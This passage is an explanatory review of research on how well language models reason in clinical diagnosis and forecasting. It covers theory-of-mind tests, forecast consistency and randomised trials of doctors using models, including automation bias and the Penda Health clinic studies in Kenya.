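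Unpublished cases test more directly whether a model is relying on memory, provided they are as hard as the published ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPT-4 on common clinical scenarios and challenging cases*, Rutledge found that GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis among its top six in 61.1 per cent of difficult unpublished cases. The study's published cases were common scenarios, so a lower score on the unpublished ones may only reflect their difficulty. Comparing similar cases from before and after a model's training data ends is fairer, and the studies that did this with New England Journal of Medicine cases found little sign of memorisation.

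### How much one new fact should matter

In a script concordance test, a doctor reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one new fact. The doctor rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Examiners compare the rating with those of an expert panel, usually giving full marks for the panel's most common rating and part marks for others the panel chose. If six experts chose +1, three chose 0 and one chose +2, a doctor would earn 1 mark for choosing +1, 0.5 for 0 and 0.17 for +2.

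Specialists don't get full marks on a script concordance test because they disagree with one another. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues tested 155 people in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009). Specialists averaged 77 out of 100, trainee specialists 71 and medical students 52.

In 2025 Liam McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 questions of this type. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 67.8 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 63.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The stronger models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The models are unlikely to have seen many of the answers, because nine of the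 ten sets of questions were previously unreleased, according to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*

The models also reacted too strongly to new facts. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that they chose −2 and +2 too often and zero too rarely. Their training text may encourage this, because writers tend to mention a symptom only when it matters to the diagnosis, while a real patient's notes contain many findings that don't.

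The scale may cause some of the overreaction. Suppose a diagnosis has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and a new finding is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The chance rises to 56 per cent, and one doctor might rate that change +1 while another rates it +2. This ambiguity doesn't explain why models seldom chose zero, which has a clear meaning.

In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a similar task, using 194 cases drawn from the notes of real emergency patients. Each case had several competing diagnoses, and the evidence arrived in stages. Two emergency physicians rated every stage separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The two physicians gave identical ratings only 52.6 per cent of the time, but their final rankings of the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.77. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.2,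 had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' agreed ranking, which was lower than the correlation between the two physicians.

Reasoning at length did not help here, although it had seemed to help on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked diagnoses significantly worse with it, and gave a nonzero rating 737 times, compared with 418 without it. Developers train models to reason mainly on problems with one checkable answer, which may prepare them poorly to recognize when a finding means little.

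The models improved a lot when they were given the physicians' reasons for their ratings. GPT-5.2 put the right diagnosis first in 70 per cent of cases without the reasons and 85 per cent with them. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models had the medical knowledge but had trouble updating on new evidence, though they acknowledge that the reasons may also have pointed to the right diagnosis. Their explanation is weakened by the fact that GPT-5.2 chose the right diagnosis only 61 per cent of the time when it was given all the evidence at once and had nothing to update.

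### Small changes to stories about beliefs

The best-known altered questions come from a dispute about theory of mind. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that language models could solve false belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details so that Sam would have no reason to expect chocolate, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would.

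Ullman did the same with a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would look in the basket even when both containers were see-through. It also predicted that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, would think it was still in the basket.

Ullman also notes that one error reported in an earlier version of the paper apparently depended on an accidental double space between two sentences. GPT-3.5's most likely answer was "chocolate" with the extra space and "popcorn" without it.

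Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a model's average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the times tables. Kosinski later tested models on forty newly written tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). New stories of the usual kind rule out word-for-word memorisation, but a model could still answer correctly by learning how such stories normally end.

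Ullman's paper may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on the same changes for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave the stories to four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. The last column shows the models' average score, with half marks for answers that were nearly right or that a model later corrected.

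| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the right answer | Reasoning models on new stories |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is see-through | 0% | 94% |
| Sam can't read | 0% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | 2% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 10% | 88% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 0% | 100% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | 0% | 13% |
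| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models had mostly overcome five of the seven problems. Claude made more mistakes with its reasoning turned off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

Almost every model still failed on the last two changes. In one of the new stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude's answer described this as a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view when he came back. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly points out that a text model has never seen a transparent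 bag. But these models did well on the story with the transparent bag, so they can connect transparency with sight. They may instead miss that people who walk into a room see what is in it, which stories rarely spell out.

People might not get these two right every time. Someone might well go to the chest out of habit before looking around, and de Haan and colleagues report no human scores. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, note that adults sometimes failed altered stories in the study by Strachan and colleagues, so they consider it unsettled whether this weakness distinguishes models from people.

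Sahin and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that solve the ordinary version of the task. In two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, they tested individual attention heads, which are components that move information between words. They copied a head's output from one story into another and measured how far the model's answer shifted. One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer.

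In Qwen, largely the same attention heads responded to false beliefs, out-of-date photographs, and copies of a Python list made before the original changed. The researchers could change the model's answer about what a character believed by adding a signal from the photograph stories to the belief story. This worked about as well as adding a signal from other belief stories.

This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised stories about people looking for marbles, because memorisation wouldn't explain why it uses the same heads for Python. It also suggests that a model can solve these stories by tracking which records are out of date, without any ability specific to reasoning about minds. Such a model might account for the flower having moved while Adu was away, but not for the fact that he can now see it. Nobody has tested that explanation on the models that failed the flower story.

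### Forecasts that contradict one another

Researchers can also check forecasts by changing the question, without waiting for the outcome. Suppose they ask a model how likely a ceasefire is to last until June, and in a separate conversation how likely it is to end before then. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. If the model answers 60 and 55, at least one answer is too high.

Removing the contradiction makes the forecasts more accurate whether the ceasefire lasts or ends. Lowering each forecast by half of the excess over 100 per cent gives a 52.5 per cent chance that it lasts and a 47.5 per cent chance that it ends. The pair's average Brier score then improves from 0.231 to 0.226 if the ceasefire lasts, and from 0.281 to 0.276 if it ends.

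Other checks use the same logic. An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December, and two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A model that reacts to the wording of each question separately should break such rules more often than one that works from a stable estimate. But consistency doesn't prove skill. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question passes the ceasefire check, and a scaffold can rescale any pair of forecasts to add up to 100 per cent.

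People fail these checks too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Inconsistent answers show that a model is making errors, but they don't necessarily make it worse than a human forecaster unless people do better on the same questions.

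### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, AI systems did worse on these than on ordinary questions, and Alexander writes that the models apparently did not entirely grasp the concept. Suppose the opposition has a 40 per cent chance of winning an election, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a recession if it wins. The chance of both is 12 per cent. A forecaster asked how likely a recession is if the opposition wins might confuse this with the chance of both, and answer 12 per cent instead of 30.

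The experts Alexander talked to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of the average smart person. They expect models to improve gradually on these questions. The forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. It is unclear how far AI's tie with human forecasters on ordinary questions extends to conditional ones, but a new benchmarking experiment should have results in a few months.

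Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections and strong before the rest. When it is weak, the opposition wins 70 per cent of the time, and a recession follows 60 per cent of the time, whoever wins. When it is strong, the opposition wins 30 per cent of the time, and a recession follows 20 per cent of the time, again whoever wins. Overall, the chance of a recession is 48 per cent if the opposition wins and 32 per cent if it loses, although the election result has no effect on whether a recession follows.

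Forecasting separately for weak and strong economies removes the false effect. With ten such yes-or-no factors, a forecaster would have 1,024 combinations to consider, which is impractical for people but takes an AI only somewhat more computation. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method can't adjust for a factor that nobody includes. The Korean liver cancer registry had the same problem, because it did not record everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

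The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to score causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than the game but thinks the gap between ordinary and causal questions may be similar in both. That is an assumption, since the game has fixed rules and a program can play it many times.

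### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasts of AI progress test whether forecasting skill carries over when the world changes faster than the past suggests. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail on it. In two of the misses, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of Olympiad gold.

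One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, and people remember the surprises. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem at all. But if the errors were random, forecasters would sometimes overestimate progress, and Alexander says the top forecasters have underestimated it every year.

The AI forecasters may have copied human caution or based their own estimates on years when progress was slower. Either would make their forecasts too low. Skilled people made the same mistake, so it doesn't show that the models lack judgment. If the AI forecasters had predicted the change when the best human forecasters did not, that would have been strong evidence of judgment that goes beyond imitation.

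## Whether experts judge better with a model's help

Doctors who use a language model usually read its advice and then decide for themselves, so the result depends on both how good the advice is and how they use it. If doctors and models make different mistakes, a doctor with a model might do better than either alone. But a doctor who ignores good advice, or follows bad advice, could do worse than the model.

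### Three trials with doctors

To find out which of these happens, researchers need to score the expert alone, the expert with the model, and the model alone. Three randomised trials in medicine report all three scores.

| Task | Doctors with their usual references | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions, five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
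| Right diagnosis anywhere in a list of up to ten, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six unpublished diagnostic cases. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders awarded marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors with GPT-4 scored an estimated 2 points higher than those without it (95 per cent interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the researchers ran it only three times on each case, and the true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

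GPT-4 was more useful in the management trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In it, 92 doctors decided what to do next in cases such as a lung nodule found by chance. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent almost two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from extra thought. The marking scheme gave credit for every reasonable point and took nothing off for wrong ones, which favours long answers like those GPT-4 writes.

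GPT-4 is now an old model, and o1 later scored far higher on the same five cases. Doctors have more to gain from following a stronger model's advice.

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, with and without an early version of Google's AMIE. Two doctors read each case and listed possible diagnoses unaided, and 33.6 per cent of these lists included the right diagnosis. One doctor then revised their list using search engines and reference works, and the other could also use AMIE.

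Doctors who used AMIE improved by more than the table suggests, because they started lower. The published counts imply that 31 per cent of their unaided lists included the right diagnosis, compared with 36 per cent in the search group. With AMIE, they added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while doctors with search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. But almost all of AMIE's advantage came from right diagnoses placed lower down the list. Its users put the right diagnosis first in 25.2 per cent of cases, compared with 24.3 per cent for doctors with search.

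### Why a doctor can score below the model

Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 70, only the model is right about 20, only the doctor is right about 5, and both are wrong about the last 5. Working alone, the doctor gets 75 right and the model gets 90. The doctor then sees the model's answers and can switch to them.

| How the doctor treats the advice | Errors corrected, out of 20 | Right answers abandoned, out of 5 | Patients diagnosed correctly |
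|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Accepts 40% of advice, right or wrong | 8 | 2 | 81 |
| Accepts 60% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice | 12 | 2 | 85 |
| Always switches | 20 | 5 | 90 |
| Accepts 90% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice | 18 | 1 | 92 |

The doctor who accepts 60 per cent of correct advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice can partly tell them apart, but still finishes 5 points below the model. When only one of them is right, it is the model four times out of five, so to beat the model the doctor has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate of correct advice. A doctor who can't tell the difference does best by always accepting the model's advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

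A trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya provides good evidence that clinicians discount correct advice. The clinics use a tool called AI Consult, which reads clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified 72 per cent of the time.

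Doctors may also get less out of a model because of how they ask. In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone received the whole case and a prompt the researchers had carefully developed, while the doctors could ask whatever they liked. Only 8 of the 50 doctors used language models every week. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap, but they didn't test this. In the AMIE trial, doctors asked about three questions per case, averaging nine words each. These questions resemble search engine queries, but that doesn't show that longer ones would have helped.

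Another possibility is that doctors can't tell when a model is right, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, offers this as a hypothesis and contrasts it with breast screening, where software marks a suspicious area and the radiologist only has to look at it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support of this kind raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. The contrast fits the hypothesis, but screening software differs from a chatbot in many other ways.

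### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the stronger of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

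The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One research team found both patterns using the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

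Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may also be that a person had the final say in over 95 per cent of the combinations. Someone who tends to stick with their own answer when the AI disagrees will usually be right to do so if they are more accurate than the AI.

Comparing a team with the higher-scoring of its two members is a slightly harsh test, because that member's score may be partly luck. The experiments also predate most trials of modern language models, and many involved tasks such as classifying images. Still, all three medical trials fit the pattern. In each, the model alone had the highest score, ahead of the doctors who used it.

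These results have led some doctors to question whether humans should supervise AI. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with AI, at least for tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient, so in the example of 100 patients, there would be more cases that only the doctor gets right.

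People might use AI better if they could learn when it is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants got this feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, human and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, though the uncertainty interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

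If feedback is the cause, doctors who make prognoses may get too little of it to ever learn how much to trust a model, just as they seldom learn how much to trust their own judgment.

### Planted errors

Researchers measure over-reliance by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors in Pakistan worked on six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70 per cent consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

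The doctors who received the errors scored significantly lower. A newsletter by Patel gives the averages as 73.3 and 84.9 per cent, a difference of 11.6 points, but describes the gap as 14 points, which may be an adjusted figure. Patel attributes the gap to exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice, and only one group's contained errors. The trial therefore shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether they do worse than doctors with no advice. It also doesn't show whether the course made them more careful, because every doctor had taken it.

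*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that in a study of 223 health professionals, correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline without help.

The largest effects come from mammography. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

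An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a study of ten breast-screening readers, their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. People can over-rely on human advice too. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed doctors' judgments about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

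The advice in all these experiments contains far more errors than a good model would make, so they show that people can be misled, but not how often it happens in practice. If, for example, correct advice raised a doctor's accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent and wrong advice lowered it to 55, the advice would help overall as long as less than a third of it was wrong. If a tenth of it was wrong, the doctor would average 82 per cent.

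In one trial with real patients, doctors apparently didn't copy the model. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and gave the specialist a report. Researchers did little better than chance at telling these specialists' notes from those of specialists without the chatbot, according to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. This is reassuring about over-reliance, but it also suggests that the chatbot barely affected the doctors' decisions.

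### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI might become worse at working without it. Sánchez's review found only one study that tested this directly, and it did not involve a language model. Doctors at four Polish centres began using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the software.

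A drop of that size would matter to patients, because removing these growths prevents cancer. But the study had no control group, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. It also can't show whether the effect lasts. Diagnosis with a chatbot may be different, since doctors could learn more from a model that explains its reasoning than from a box on a screen.

### Changing how doctors and models work together

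In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the cases and marking scheme from the diagnostic trial, but told doctors how to use the model. Seventy doctors pasted the full case into a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's opinion before writing their own answers. The other group wrote their answers first, entered them along with the case, and then received the model's opinion and a summary of where their answers and the model's matched and differed.

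| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the model's opinion | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first and then revised | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

These gains are much larger than the 2 points in the original trial. Pasting in the whole case may explain the difference, which would support the idea that poor prompting had held doctors back. But these doctors took part a year later, more of them used AI regularly, and those who answered before seeing the model's opinion also had a second chance to think. The difference between seeing the model's opinion before answering and seeing it afterward could be due to chance.

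The doctors still did not beat the model. When those who answered before seeing the model's answer revised their own, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But their marks would also have risen more often than they fell if they had simply copied the model.

The model was supposed to form an independent opinion by analysing each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it already had those answers, and the transcripts suggest that they influenced its analysis. If a model repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor may take that as confirmation. Developers could prevent this influence by having the model answer before it receives the doctor's opinion.

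Warnings about individual answers may reduce over-reliance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on the opinions of three other models. They scored significantly higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. The ratings may work less well on natural errors, because different models often make the same mistakes but had no particular reason to share the planted ones.

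The evidence is mixed on whether training helps doctors use a model well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a model after a course on AI, but the doctors in Pakistan had taken such a course and the planted errors still misled them. A course can teach someone to write better prompts, but that doesn't help much with recognising a plausible wrong answer.

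Another option is to combine the expert's and the model's judgments statistically, instead of leaving the expert to do it. Berger and colleagues say there is good evidence that combining independent human and AI judgments this way beats either alone. With averaging, nobody has to decide whom to trust in each case, but it works only for numerical judgments, such as probabilities.

### Forecasting with an assistant

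One experiment suggests that forecasters can benefit even from a badly calibrated assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people make forecasts with the help of a chatbot. The researchers told one version to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events had happened before. A control group used a weaker model that gave no probabilities. Both assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter over the control group.

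Good calibration therefore can't be the main reason the assistants helped. They may have supplied facts or arguments that people hadn't considered. An overconfident forecast can also be useful to someone who only partly believes it. Suppose an event has a 75 per cent chance of happening, a person would forecast 50 per cent alone, and the assistant forecasts 95. If the person moves to 65, their expected Brier score is 0.198, which is better than the 0.25 from their own forecast or the 0.228 from copying the assistant. The quality of the advice probably still mattered somewhat, because the careful assistant helped more once the researchers left out one unusual question.

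Those participants weren't superforecasters, who have less to learn from an assistant. Good Judgment maintains that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters and AI together. ForecastBench and FutureEval score people and AI systems separately, so neither tests this directly, but their results help to show when it could be true. If two forecasters answer the same questions and someone averages their probabilities, then

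Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × average squared difference between their forecasts

If two equally accurate forecasters ever disagree, the average of their forecasts will have a lower mean squared error than either forecaster alone. If they typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging reduces the error by 0.0025. If one forecaster is more accurate, the simple average still beats both as long as the gap between their errors is smaller than half the average squared difference between their forecasts, which is 0.005 in this example.

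In the autumn figures, the scores of the best AI and the typical superforecaster were less than 0.001 apart. With a gap that small, averaging their forecasts should beat both if the forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points or more. Good Judgment's claim is therefore plausible for now, at least for averages. It will be less likely to hold if AI systems keep improving, because the best average will give people less and less weight. It is also less secure when a superforecaster reads the AI's forecast and then decides how far to adjust it, because people in the 106 experiments tended to do that badly when the AI alone outperformed them.

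### Patients in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health has tested a model's help in ordinary practice at its clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship, and then treat almost every kind of illness. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in about 60 per cent of visits. The next version used GPT-4o and ran automatically. It checked each part of the record as soon as the clinician finished it, because advice was awkward to follow once the clinician had explained the plan to the patient. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow mark meant there was advice the clinician could choose to read, and a red mark meant the clinician had to acknowledge an alert before continuing.

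*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When the clinics telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff from Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, so both organisations had an interest in the result.

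Clinicians in the AI group also learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of their visits that initially triggered one fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study. They may have gained skill from the tool's advice, the reverse of the skill loss in the Polish study. They may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid an alert.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 of the clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across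 clinics. At one clinic, clinicians using AI saw 329 patients, while those in the control group saw 24.

The records looked better, as they had in the earlier study. The odds that experts approved of the diagnosis and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high for the AI group's notes. But the researchers found no improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they diagnosed high blood pressure, so the better notes may exaggerate how much care improved.

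Only about 2 per cent of patients in each group had treatment failure, so the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit. A trial would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth paying for.

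Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping to catch a problem that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medication.
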